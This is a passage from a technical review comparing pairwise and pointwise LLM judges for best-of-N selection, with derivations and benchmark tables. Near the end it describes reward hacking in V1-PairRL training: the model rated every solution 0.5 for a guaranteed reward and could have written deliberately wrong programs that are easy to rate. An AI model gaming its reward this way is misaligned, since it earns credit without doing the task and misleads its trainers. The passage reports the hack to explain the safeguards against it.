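If A is listed first, the procedure records E as beating B, C and D, because E beat A and A beat those three. This reverses three correct verdicts. If C is listed first, the procedure replaces the mistaken verdict on A and E with the correct one, because A beat C and C beat E. If E is listed first, the best solution is ranked last. If the order is random, the procedure chooses the best solution 60% of the time, the second best 20% and the worst 20%.

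This is the same logic as quicksort, which picks one item, puts everything that beats it on one side and everything that loses to it on the other, and repeats this within each side. Applied to a full matrix in which every pair has one winner, the pseudocode always produces a strict ranking, so there are no ties left to break. A system that worked this way would compare every pair but leave many of the results unused, because once two solutions are on opposite sides of a third, the direct comparison between them no longer affects the ranking.

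The equations discard the ranking, so the tie-breaker determines the result, while the pseudocode produces a definite ranking that can depend heavily on an arbitrary starting order. It is unclear which of the two produced the published results. Counting wins and applying the same tie-breaker would have been simpler than either, and correct in this example.

### The convergence proof

Zhang and colleagues prove that the quantile scores converge to the true ones as the number of verdicts on each pair grows. The proof assumes that every solution has a true quality and that the judge compares each pair T times, independently. In its main form, it also assumes that the better solution wins each comparison with probability 1. Under that assumption, a single verdict per pair already gives the true ranking, so further verdicts don't change the scores.

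A more realistic extension allows noisy verdicts. The chance that i beats j now increases with the difference in their quality, and every such chance is at least m away from one half. With n solutions, all the majority verdicts are correct with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$T\ge\frac{1}{2m^2}\ln\frac{n(n-1)}{\delta}.$$

This requires 106 verdicts per pair, or 12,720 in all, for 16 solutions, a 5% chance of failure, and a judge that is right 70% of the time on every pair (m = 0.2). If the judge is right only 60% of the time, the requirement rises to 424 verdicts per pair. Counting wins needs fewer verdicts, because a solution can lose some comparisons it should have won and still come first.

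LLaMA-Berry's judge cannot supply these repeated verdicts, because it computes a probability from the model's output values and so gives the same number each time for the same question. Getting more verdicts would require varying something, such as the prompt or the judge, and the new verdicts may well share the original judge's mistakes.

The proof also assumes that there are no systematic errors, which repeated comparisons cannot remove. Even the extended model requires the better solution in every pair to win more than half of the comparisons.

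That requirement also makes the closure unnecessary. If the better solution wins every majority verdict, there are no cycles, and the closure leaves the matrix unchanged. The same proof therefore works for plain win counts, so it is not evidence that the enhanced version is better.

### Reported results

The reported scores were high for an 8-billion-parameter model in 2024. The figures are percentages, and rm@8 and rm@16 are the paper's names for its main measure with 8 and 16 rollouts:

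| Benchmark | One attempt | Majority vote, 8 | rm@8 | rm@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.6 | 89.8 | 94.9 | 96.1 |
| MATH | 47.2 | 54.8 | 69.4 | 75.3 |
| GaoKao 2023 (English) | 30.1 | 36.4 | 61.6 | 68.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.4 | 24.8 | 47.2 | 55.1 |
| College Math | 33.8 | 36.4 | 63.7 | 68.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

On the AIME, the score rose from 2 problems out of 30 to 8. Zhang and colleagues note that this beat every commercial model in their comparison except OpenAI's o1 series. Models of this size have improved much since then. For example, the PaTaRM team's Qwen3-8B started at 90.0% on MATH-500.

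Some of the results use ordinary majority voting, which makes them easier to interpret. With the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 8 rollouts per problem, a vote over the solutions in the tree scored 86.4% on GSM8K, compared with 84.7% for a vote over 128 independent samples. On MATH-500, the scores were 35.2% and 33.8%. Critique and rewriting thus seem to produce a better set of solutions than repeated sampling. Using 8 rollouts instead of 128 samples reduces computation by less than a factor of 16, because each rollout requires a solution, a critique and the judge's comparisons.

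### What rm@k measures

The original version of the LLaMA-Berry paper defines rm@k as a form of pass@k. It gives the standard pass@k formula, which uses the number of solutions and the number of correct ones, and states that rm@k "follows the same definition but sorts the samples by their reward values". A later version describes rm@k as best-of-N with a reward model, whose accuracy would be the natural way to test the judge's ranking.

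Sorting the solutions changes neither number, so it has no effect unless the system then discards all but the top k. With k rollouts, the tree has only about k solutions, so there is almost nothing to discard. By this definition, rm@16 is close to the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the 16 or so in the tree. The final ranking would hardly affect rm@16, though the judge could still affect it by guiding the search.

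The results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, suggest that the measure worked this way in practice. The 8B model got 30.4% of the questions right with one attempt, and its rm@16 was 92.4%. In the same comparison, o1 scored 78.0%. Each question has four options, so 16 independent random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. It seems unlikely that a 2B judge trained only on mathematics could make a small model so much better than o1 at science.

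LLaMA-Berry's rm@16 also looks more like coverage than selection accuracy when compared with Brown and colleagues' results. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 16 rollouts, LLaMA-Berry's majority vote scored 39.6% on MATH-500 and its rm@16 was 63.8%. In Brown and colleagues' tests of the same model, the selection method that gained most from extra candidates reached about 41%, close to LLaMA-Berry's majority vote, while coverage was about twice as high with only 100 candidates. However, the two studies used different problems and different ways of producing solutions.

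If rm@k is a form of coverage, the AIME result means that the search found correct solutions to eight problems, not that the system could identify them. Repetition alone could account for part of the increase, since a model that solves a problem one time in 20 has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. The fair baseline would be pass@16 of independent samples, but the paper compares rm@k with single attempts and majority votes.

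### The ablation

An ablation study removes or replaces parts of a system to see how much each contributes. LLaMA-Berry's ablation replaces the trained judge with the 8B model's own scores for its solutions:

| Method, with 16 samples or rollouts where relevant | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 76.6 | 46.2 | 6.7 |
| One critique and rewrite | 84.4 | 55.4 | 10.0 |
| Majority vote over repeated samples | 88.9 | 48.2 | 10.0 |
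| Tree search with the model's own scores | 81.4 | 36.4 | 6.7 |
| Tree search with the pairwise judge | 96.1 | 76.6 | 26.7 |

The last two rows are both labelled rm@16 and show an apparent gain of 40 points on MATH-500 from the trained judge, but the row for the model's own scores almost certainly measures the accuracy of a single chosen solution rather than coverage. A tree of 16 attempts should contain a correct solution to at least as many problems as the model solves in one attempt, but the result in that row is about ten points lower than the model's single-attempt result.

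This leaves two explanations, and we can't tell from the published figures which is right. The pairwise judge's row may also measure a single chosen solution, in which case the judge was remarkably good at selection and the GPQA result is hard to explain. Or the two rows may use different measures, in which case much of the 40-point gap comes from comparing one system's coverage with the other's accuracy. The second explanation is more likely, given the GPQA result.

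Even if both rows measure the same thing, the two judges differ in too many ways for the results to show that pairwise judging helps. One is a general-purpose model with no training for the task, while the other was trained on nearly eight million mathematics examples. To isolate the effect of pairwise comparison, Zhang and colleagues would have needed to train the same 2B model on the same data to score one solution at a time. They also didn't test plain win counts or Borda scores in place of the closure, so the study can't show whether the enhanced Borda count improved the results or made them worse.

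## Alternatives to comparing every pair

Most comparisons in a round robin are between candidates that should not win. If only one of 16 candidates is correct, 105 of the 120 comparisons are between two wrong solutions. Best-of-N only needs a winner, so some methods skip most of these comparisons, and others don't compare pairs at all.

### Counting the calls

A knockout tournament pairs the candidates at random, drops the loser of each match, and repeats this with the winners until one is left. A running-champion scan goes through the candidates once. The current champion meets the next candidate, and the winner becomes the new champion. With either method each match removes one candidate, so finding a winner takes N − 1 matches. A judge that can read up to 16 solutions at once needs even fewer calls:

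| Method | Calls for 16 candidates | Calls for 64 candidates | Solutions read (64) | Consecutive rounds (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores | 16 | 64 | 64 | 1 |
| Round robin | 120 | 2,016 | 4,032 | 1 |
| Knockout | 15 | 63 | 126 | 6 |
| Running champion | 15 | 63 | 126 | 63 |
| Groups of up to 16 | 1 | 5 | 68 | 2 |

Judging each pair in both orders is meant to cancel any bias toward the solution shown first or second, but it doubles the number of calls for the three pairwise methods. With 64 candidates, a round robin then takes 4,032 calls and a knockout takes 126.

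Judging each pair in only one order is risky if the order is fixed. In a test in *The Format is the Filter* (2026), the candidate listed first always appeared first in its comparisons, and the one listed last always appeared second. On prompts with four candidates, a DeepSeek judge chose the last one 44.6% of the time and a Nemotron judge chose the first one 67.5% of the time. Without a position effect, both figures would be about 25%. Randomizing the order for each match requires no extra judge calls and removes the advantage of a particular place in the list, although the judge's bias still adds noise.

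Some researchers consider comparisons unnecessary even when they are feasible. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) tested a pointwise judge, ProofGrader, against a round robin and a knockout. ProofGrader chose better proofs at every number of candidates tested. Both tournaments chose proofs that were better than the average candidate, and the round robin might have kept improving beyond 16 candidates. The paper concludes that a strong scoring function with plenty of context matters more than pairwise procedures. Mahdavi and colleagues, who found no clear winner in their own tests, note that earlier studies of proofs disagreed on this question.

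### What a knockout gives up

In a knockout, one wrong judgment can eliminate the best candidate. If only one of 16 candidates is right, it has to win four matches in a row. A judge that picks a right solution over a wrong one with probability q will choose the right candidate with probability q⁴, which is 24% for q = 0.7 and 66% for q = 0.9. With q = 0.7, a round robin would choose the right candidate slightly less than half the time, but it takes eight times as many comparisons as a knockout.

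A knockout could use the same 120 comparisons by judging each match eight times and taking the majority verdict, with a coin toss for ties. The right candidate would then win each match 87% of the time and the tournament 58% of the time, which is better than the round robin. These figures assume that the eight verdicts are independent, which may not be true when the same match is repeated. A round robin at least tests each candidate against different opponents.

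The running-champion scan does worse than the knockout, though both use the same number of comparisons. At q = 0.7, a correct candidate that comes last is chosen 70% of the time, because it has to win only one match. If it comes first, it has to win 15 in a row, which happens 0.5% of the time. The average over all positions is about 15%.

The difference is larger when several candidates are right. Suppose a share p of the candidates entering a knockout round is right. A winner is right if both candidates in its match were right, or if one was and the judge chose it, so the share after the round is

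$$p^2+2p(1-p)\,q .$$

If a quarter of the initial candidates are right and q = 0.7, this share rises to 61% after four rounds, enough for 16 candidates, and to 79% after six rounds, enough for 64. In a long scan, the chance that the champion is right settles at

$$\frac{pq}{pq+(1-p)(1-q)},$$

which is 44% here. More candidates do not raise it, because each new challenger may replace a right champion by mistake.

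Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, prove that a knockout's chance of success approaches 100% as N grows, provided that the model sometimes writes a right solution and the judge is right more than half of the time on every mixed pair. If each match takes the majority of K independent verdicts, the probability of failure is at most

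$$(1-p)^N+\lceil\log_2 N\rceil\,e^{-2K(q-1/2)^2}.$$

The first term is the chance that no candidate is right, and the second is an upper bound on the chance that a right candidate loses to a wrong one during the rounds. The condition on the judge fails if even one persuasive wrong solution usually beats the right ones.

For such cases they propose a league, which compares each candidate with a few randomly chosen opponents and returns the one with the best average result. This estimates the Borda score from a sample. The league requires some correct candidate to have a higher average win rate than every incorrect one, so a correct candidate can lose to one of the incorrect ones and still come first. Neither method's condition implies the other's.

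Chen and colleagues tested both methods on GPQA, using a mixture of two models with about 70 billion parameters each to write and judge the answers. The knockout raised accuracy from 45% to 55% with 64 candidates, and a full league raised it to 53% with 16. Given the same candidates, the two methods differed little. In the 16-candidate league, accuracy stopped improving once each candidate had met four or five opponents, which takes at most 80 match-ups instead of 120.

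A knockout can also produce grades. In *Knockout LLM Assessment*, Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025) had the judge mark both answers in every match, then averaged each answer's marks. Across tests with three Llama judges on exam answers and translations, the average correlation with expert marks was 0.405 when the judge read each answer alone, 0.441 in a knockout, and 0.475 in a knockout that presented each pair in both orders. For the largest judge on translation, however, the correlation fell from 0.397 to 0.268, even with both orders.

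### PairJudge RM

*PairJudge RM* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a judge for knockout tournaments between solutions to mathematics problems. The judge reads a problem and two solutions, writes out a check of both, and labels each one correct or incorrect.

The tournament groups solutions with the same final answer into teams and matches only solutions from different teams. If the judge labels one solution correct and the other incorrect, the correct one advances. If it labels both correct, one advances at random. If it labels both incorrect, both drop out. The tournament ends early when only one team is left. As written, the procedure can eliminate every candidate, and the paper does not specify what happens then.

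To build the training set, the team started with about 860,000 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection. They removed proofs, multiple-choice questions and badly formatted problems, which left about 426,000. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 24 solutions to each. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then judged knockout tournaments for the problems that had both right and wrong solutions. It labelled both solutions correctly in 1.3 million of its 2.2 million comparisons, and 432,000 of these also followed the required format. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reproduce those written judgements.

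The paper compares the result with seven pointwise reward models, three of them outcome models and four process models. These are the percentages of problems solved with 64 candidates:

| Test | Solutions written by | One attempt | Best pointwise judge | Majority vote | PairJudge RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 42.0 | 56.2 | 58.8 | 65.6 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B | 73.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 80.4 |
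| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-70B | 59.2 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 77.4 |
| OlympiadBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 12.3 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 25.5 |
| OlympiadBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7 | 41.0 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| OlympiadBench | Llama-3.1-70B | 25.9 | 32.4 | 36.7 | 37.8 |

PairJudge RM beat the best competing reward model by an average of 6.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.9 on OlympiadBench in tests with 16, 32 and 64 candidates. Its average lead over majority voting was smaller, at 3.6 and 1.1 points. It trailed voting in two of the nine OlympiadBench settings, although the paper describes it as consistently better.

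These results do not show that judging in pairs caused the gain. The pointwise models gave scores without written reasoning, while PairJudge RM wrote out its checks, which takes far more computation per call. In the same comparison, a pairwise judge that gave only scores averaged 62.4% on MATH-500, lower than all seven pointwise models.

In a second, more informative experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a pointwise critic that also writes out its reasoning, using the same problems, solutions and amount of computation. The pairwise judge labelled 70.4% of solutions correctly on MATH-500 and 64.2% on OlympiadBench, compared with 67.7% and 56.9% for the critic. The two solutions in a test pair always had different answers, so the pairwise judge could infer that at least one was wrong. It has the same advantage in a real tournament, because the teams don't pair solutions that have the same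 answer.

The pairwise judge also did better than the critic at best-of-N on MATH-500, whether the critic removed wrong solutions before a vote or ranked solutions by its probability of the word "correct". Those probabilities could be erratic. The critic gave 0.0006 and 0.9999 to two nearly identical correct solutions to a problem about a hexagon.

### Elo ratings and the Reward Reasoning Model

Elo ratings, named after the chess player and physicist Arpad Elo, turn the results of matches into scores. If candidates i and j have ratings R_i and R_j, the predicted chance that i wins is

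$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}} .$$

Elo ratings use the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, where a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning and a lead of 400 means 91%. After each match, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. The final ratings therefore depend slightly on the order of the matches.

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the results at once avoids this. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) does so for mathematical proofs, after OpenAI's o4-mini has compared every pair. When every pair has been compared equally often, however, the fitted ratings rank the candidates in the same order as their win counts. Ratings are more useful when many comparisons are missing, because they account for the strength of each candidate's opponents. Swiss-system schedules, such as the one in Singh and colleagues' V1-Infer, leave out many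 comparisons by pairing candidates with similar results.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) tests Elo ratings and a knockout with the same pairwise judge. The judge reasons at length before naming the better of two responses, and may not declare a tie. Its training set had about 420,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning rewarded it with +1 for choosing the preferred response and −1 otherwise. These are the percentages of MATH problems solved when it chose among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct:

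| Schedule | Pairs compared | 7B judge, 1 verdict per pair | 7B judge, 8 verdicts | 32B judge, 1 verdict | 32B judge, 8 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| Elo, round robin | 28 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.3 | 90.5 |

Elo ratings did better every time, but by at most 0.3 points, and they required four times as many comparisons. Using the larger judge made a much bigger difference.

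The judge's quality also mattered more than the schedule in a larger test with 32 candidates per problem. Using a knockout, the 32B judge chose a correct solution to 89.8% of the MATH problems, compared with 56.9% for GPT-4o and 56.3% for a pointwise scalar model. Much of the improvement probably came from reasoning before answering. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, which tests single comparisons, the version that reasoned first scored 98.3%, while a version trained on the same pairs to answer immediately scored 90.9%.

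*Reward Reasoning Model* also uses Elo ratings as rewards for reinforcement learning, and samples the matches to save computation. It draws four random opponents for each response in a group of eight, which gives 32 matches. A full round robin needs only 28, so sampling saves computation only with larger groups or fewer opponents.

### Showing the judge all the candidates

*GenSelect* puts all the candidates into one prompt and has a reasoning model give the number of the best one. The instructions are to group the solutions by final answer, discard those with clear errors and compare the rest. Pointwise judges cannot do this grouping. Because the prompt includes every candidate, the model's choice may partly depend on how common each answer is.

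The model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, limits how many candidates it can compare in one call. QwQ-32B's window is 40,960 tokens, which must also hold the model's reasoning. *GenSelect* therefore uses summaries of the solutions, and splits the candidates into groups when there are more than about 16. With 64 candidates, the model picks a winner from each of four groups of 16, using one call per group, and then picks among the four winners in a fifth call.

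The main test used 256 problems from the AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), with 64 solutions to each from QwQ-32B. A majority vote solved 68.4%, and a scalar reward model with 72 billion parameters solved 66.8%. QwQ solved 69.1% when it judged each solution separately and 72.1% with GenSelect. Repeating the GenSelect selection eight times and taking a vote raised this to 73.4%. A correct answer was present for 85.2% of the problems, so the best method missed an available correct answer on about 12% of the problems.

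Group size made almost no difference to accuracy. A single run scored 72.1% with pairs, 72.6% with groups of four, 72.3% with groups of eight and 72.1% with groups of 16. Larger groups mainly save calls, since groups of 16 matched the accuracy of pairs with five calls instead of 63.

Small models need training to do this well. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, took Qwen3-1.7B and rewarded it through reinforcement learning for choosing a correct solution. The training set came from 37,000 mathematics problems, with 2 to 16 candidates at a time, of which at least one and at most half were correct. The selectors then chose among eight solutions written by the original 1.7B model:

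| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 45.4% | 37.9% | 25.0% |
| Majority vote | 63.3% | 52.6% | 25.0% |
| 1.7B selector, only prompted | 48.8% | 38.3% | 26.7% |
| 1.7B selector, trained | 65.0% | 54.2% | 36.3% |
| 8B selector, only prompted | 65.8% | 55.4% | 38.8% |
| Pass@8 | 70.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Without training, the small selector was barely better than a single attempt and far worse than a vote on the AIME. Training brought it close to a model almost five times its size. It beat the vote by less than two points on each AIME, which has only 30 problems, but by 11 on the HMMT. The trained selector also worked on solutions from stronger models. With those from Qwen3-8B, it scored 56.3% on the HMMT, out of a possible 56.7%.

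### Why voting is hard to beat in mathematics

Majority voting suits mathematics well because correct solutions share a final answer, while mistakes are often scattered. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over 14 wrong answers, so that each has a probability of 5%. Among 64 candidates, about 19 will give the right answer and about three will give each wrong one, so the vote will almost certainly be right. In the PairJudge RM tests, voting had a higher average than every reward model except PairJudge RM on both benchmarks.

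The weighted vote that Montgomery and colleagues used has a more general form, in which each final answer a gets the total

$$V(a)=\sum_{i\,:\,\text{answer}_i=a} w(r_i),$$

where r_i is the score of candidate i and w is an increasing function. Suppose five candidates give one answer and score 0.3 each, while two give another answer and score 0.9 each. A plain vote returns the first answer. If w(r) = r, the totals are 1.5 and 1.8, and the second answer wins.

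Unlike best-of-N, this rule needs scores with a meaningful zero. Adding 1 to every score in the example changes the totals to 6.5 and 3.8, so the first answer wins again. Bradley–Terry scores include an arbitrary constant of this kind. Exponential weights, w(r) = e^{βr}, avoid this problem because adding a constant to the scores multiplies every total by the same factor. The developer still has to choose β. At β = 0 the rule is a plain vote, and at very large values it returns the highest-scoring candidate's answer. In the example, the second answer wins only if β is above about 1.5.

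Weighted voting often does better than picking the highest-scoring solution, as it did in Montgomery and colleagues' tests and in *GenSelect*'s tests of the 72B reward model.

### Best-of-Majority

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves that plain voting, weighted voting and best-of-N can all keep failing no matter how many candidates the model generates. The theorems cover methods that submit several answers, but only the single-answer case is relevant here.

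Weighted voting can fail even with a perfect judge. Suppose 20% of candidates give the right answer, which deserves a score of 1, and 80% give another answer, which deserves 0.5. With w(r) = r, the right answer gets a total weight of 0.2 per candidate sampled and the other gets 0.4, so the other answer wins. This example depends on partial credit, since wrong answers cannot win if they all get a weight of zero. But real judges give partial scores to wrong answers, so a common mistake can still beat the right answer.

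Best-of-N has the opposite weakness, since a rare wrong answer can win if the judge overrates it. Suppose the judge is perfect except that it gives full marks to a wrong answer found in 1% of samples. Its mean squared error is only 0.01, but that answer has a 15% chance of appearing among 16 candidates and a 99% chance among 500. If the right answer scores even slightly below full marks, best-of-N will almost always choose the wrong one when N is large.

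Di and colleagues combine the two methods. Best-of-Majority discards every answer whose share of the candidates is below a threshold α, then returns the remaining answer with the highest score. This works because a judge with a small average error cannot be badly wrong about a common answer. If the mean squared error is ε² and an answer makes up a share f of the model's samples, the judge's error on that answer is at most

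$$\sqrt{\varepsilon^2/f}.$$

With ε² = 0.01, a right answer found in 20% of samples must score at least 0.78, and a wrong answer found in 15% can score at most 0.26. The main risk is an overrated wrong answer found in only 1% of samples, which the threshold removes.

With a suitable threshold, and apart from the judge's error on the right answer itself, the worst-case loss is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon^2/p},$$

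where p is the probability that the model gives the right answer. This does not grow with N, and Di and colleagues prove that no other method has a better worst case, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The guarantee requires many candidates, about 500 in the example with p = 0.2. It also requires a threshold below p, which is unknown in practice. If the right answer is rarer than the threshold, the method throws it away.

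One test of Best-of-Majority used 500 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, generated by Qwen3-4B and scored by a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The scores were averaged over the candidates with the same answer. Choosing the answer with the highest average (best-of-N) solved 83.6% of the problems, a plain vote solved 86.4%, and Best-of-Majority solved between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the threshold. Its best result, only five problems better than the vote, came from trying several thresholds on the test problems themselves. On the AIME, best-of-N tended to get worse as the number of candidates rose from 100 to 2,000, while Best-of-Majority stayed roughly level and beat both other methods with 200 or more candidates.

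Discarding rare answers could also make a full round robin practical. If 64 candidates contain only five answers that pass the threshold, comparing one solution for each takes ten comparisons instead of 2,016. The result then depends on which solution represents each answer. Using three solutions per answer would make the result less dependent on that choice, and would take 90 comparisons if only solutions with different answers were compared.

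## Whether comparison picks more correct solutions at equal cost

Choosing among candidate solutions still matters for the strongest models. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* that on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of tasks for AI agents, the share of tasks solved is 13.0 percentage points higher with five attempts than with one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 20.9 points higher for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. A judge that always picked a correct attempt when there was one would achieve the full gain. Researchers disagree about whether real judges pick more correct solutions by comparing them or by scoring them separately, and many published tests give one method more computation than the other.

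A fair test uses the same model for pairwise and pointwise judging, with the same training data if the judge is trained. Both methods choose among the same candidates and use the same amount of compute. In mathematics, the test also needs a majority vote as a baseline, since voting requires no more model calls once the candidates exist.

Equal numbers of calls do not mean equal cost, because a pairwise judge reads two solutions per call. With 16 candidates, the amounts are:

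| Method | Calls | Solutions read |
|---|---|---|
| One pointwise score per candidate | 16 | 16 |
| 16 comparisons | 16 | 32 |
| 48 comparisons | 48 | 96 |
| Six pointwise scores per candidate | 96 | 96 |

The last two methods read the same number of solutions, but the pointwise judge reads the problem twice as often and writes twice as many evaluations. The total price of the tokens is therefore a better measure of cost than either column.

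### How V1-Infer ranks candidates

The V1 study, which Singh and colleagues released in March 2026, makes the best-known case for comparison. It introduces V1-Infer, a procedure for ranking candidates with an existing model, and V1-PairRL, a method for training a model. In both, the model judges its own solutions.

In V1-Infer, the judge reads two solutions in one prompt and rates each from 1 to 10. The higher rating wins, and equal ratings are a tie. Each result has a weight that depends on the gap between the ratings r_i and r_j:

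$$w_{ij}=\max\left(\frac{|r_i-r_j|}{9},\;0.1\right).$$

A candidate's score is its weighted win rate over the opponents it has met, where v_ij is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss:

$$\mu_i=\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}.$$

The procedure begins with a coverage phase, which compares random pairs and then adds comparisons for any candidate that has had fewer than two, matching it with those whose current scores are closest. The remaining comparisons follow a Swiss system, as in chess tournaments. Each round sorts the candidates by score and pairs each with a nearby candidate at most eight places below it. Singh and colleagues capped the total number of comparisons at one, two or three times the number of candidates, so a pool of 16 got at most 48 of the 120 possible comparisons.

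If all weights were equal and every candidate met every other, μ_i would be the Borda score divided by N − 1 and would give the same ranking, but the weights change this. Ratings are whole numbers, so a one-point gap has a weight of 0.11, and the minimum of 0.1 applies only to ties. For a candidate with no ties, μ_i is the total margin of its wins divided by the total margin of all its matches. A candidate that wins twice by 10 to 1 and loses once by 7 to 8 scores 18/19, or about 0.95, while one that wins all three matches by a single point scores 1.

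The scores also depend on the choice of opponents. A Borda score averages over the whole field, while the Swiss system gives strong candidates strong opponents. μ_i does not correct for that, but fitting a Bradley–Terry model would. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) fits one after comparing each of 20 solutions with four random opponents. On 192 programming problems, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 61% with one attempt and 72% when it chose among its own 20 solutions this way. At least one of the 20 was correct on 83% of the problems, so the selection closed half of the gap between 61% and 83%.

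Singh and colleagues justify the Swiss pairing with the Bradley–Terry model, under which close matches are the most informative. If the stronger candidate wins with probability p, one comparison provides p(1 − p) units of information about the difference in strength, which is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when p = 0.9. But p(1 − p) is also the variance of the verdict. Fitting a model to the verdicts can use this information, whereas a win rate is calculated from the unadjusted verdicts, so even matches add the most noise to it. In their test of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench-v6, Swiss pairing scored 76.3% and random pairing 72.5% with the same number of comparisons, a difference of five problems.

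### V1's gains and what they cost

These are the percentage points that V1-Infer gained over pointwise scoring when both chose among 16 candidates:

| Benchmark | Problems | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 165 | +7.3 | +6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench-v5 | 279 | +8.6 | +4.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 30 | +10.0 | +6.7 |

On CodeContests, for example, GPT-OSS-20B rose from 66.1% to 73.3%. On the HMMT, the gains were about three problems in one case and two in the other. The pointwise judge used the same 1-to-10 scale but scored each candidate only once, while V1-Infer could make up to 48 comparisons, reading up to six times as many solutions.

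Singh and colleagues also tested SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug reports from real Python projects. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each bug and judged them from the bug report and the patches alone, without running any code. The patches it chose by pairwise comparison fixed 33.3% of the bugs, and those it chose by pointwise scoring fixed 28.3%. The first patch for each bug, taken without any judging, fixed 26.3%.

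One test on programming problems gave both methods 64 calls, including those that wrote the solutions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved about 45% of the problems with V1-Infer and about 33% with pointwise scoring. V1-Infer used the calls to write 16 solutions and make 48 comparisons, while the pointwise method used them to write 32 solutions and score each once. The pointwise method could also have used 64 calls to write 16 solutions and score each three times, and averaging those scores would have broken some ties.

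Ties probably explain much of the pointwise judge's weakness. On one LiveCodeBench problem, only four of the 16 solutions were correct, but the judge gave 12 of the 16 a score of 10 out of 10 and chose one that was too slow for large inputs. A random choice among those 12 would have been correct at most a third of the time. V1-Infer chose a correct solution. On another problem, the pointwise judge ranked a wrong solution above the only correct one, scoring them 10 and 8, and V1-Infer again chose correctly.

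The five SWE-bench rankings that Singh and colleagues publish also suggest that scores were tied. One pointwise ranking lists the patches as 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 5, and the other four also consist mostly of runs in the original order, as happens when a program sorts tied scores. If such ties were common, the pointwise method often took the earliest patch with the top score, which would explain why it scored only two points higher than always taking the first patch. The pairwise judge also made mistakes, and in one of the five examples it rejected a short, correct fix in favour of a more elaborate patch that did not work.

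V1-Infer can also guide a search. In recursive self-aggregation, a model repeatedly merges groups of solutions into new ones. After every second round, Singh and colleagues had the model judge its 16 current solutions and kept the best eight. On the 2025 AIME, selection by comparison reached 90% early and levelled off at 93.3%, while pointwise selection improved more slowly given the same waiting time.

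The study leaves out majority voting because it works only when solutions have final answers to match. AIME and HMMT solutions do have such answers, so the study could have included majority voting as a baseline for mathematics. Without that baseline, V1-Infer's ten-point gain over pointwise scoring does not show that it beats majority voting, which needs no model calls beyond those that generate the solutions.

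### Training the solver and the judge together

V1-PairRL trains one model to write programs and to compare them. For each training problem the model writes four solutions, and a test suite checks them. The model then rates pairs of its own solutions. Its ratings v_A and v_B, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, earn the reward

$$\frac12\sum_{i\in\{A,B\}}\mathbf 1\bigl[|v_i-y_i|\le0.2\bigr]\,\bigl(1-|v_i-y_i|\bigr),$$

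where y_i is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. A rating more than 0.2 away from the truth earns nothing.

That cut-off prevents a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without getting better at the task. Without the cut-off, the model learned to rate every solution 0.5, which always earns half the reward. For a solution that is correct with probability p, the expected reward for a rating v would be

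$$pv+(1-p)(1-v).$$

When p is 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 for every rating, so moving the rating away from 0.5 doesn't raise it. With the cut-off, a rating of 0.5 receives zero reward.

In the other form of hacking, the model could start writing empty or obviously wrong programs, because these are easy to rate near 0. This could happen when the training pairs could include two wrong solutions, so Singh and colleagues train the judge only on pairs with at least one correct solution.

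The pairwise and pointwise models were both versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on 24,000 programming problems, with four solutions and four judgements per problem. Their training differed only in that the pairwise model compared two solutions at a time, while the pointwise model, V1-PointRL, rated them one at a time. Choosing among 16 candidates, the pairwise model solved 53.9% of LiveCodeBench-v5 and the pointwise model 47.4%. The pairwise model also led by 6.8 points on LiveCodeBench-v6 and 7.3 on CodeContests.

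This test gives both judges the same training problems, but the pairwise model rates each candidate more often. On LiveCodeBench-v5 it made 32 comparisons, which gave each candidate four ratings on average, while the pointwise model rated each candidate once. The reward also pushes the pointwise model towards the ends of its scale, so a wrong solution that it mistakes for a correct one tends to get the same top score as a correct solution, with no further rating to separate them. Some of the pairwise model's lead may therefore come from averaging several ratings.

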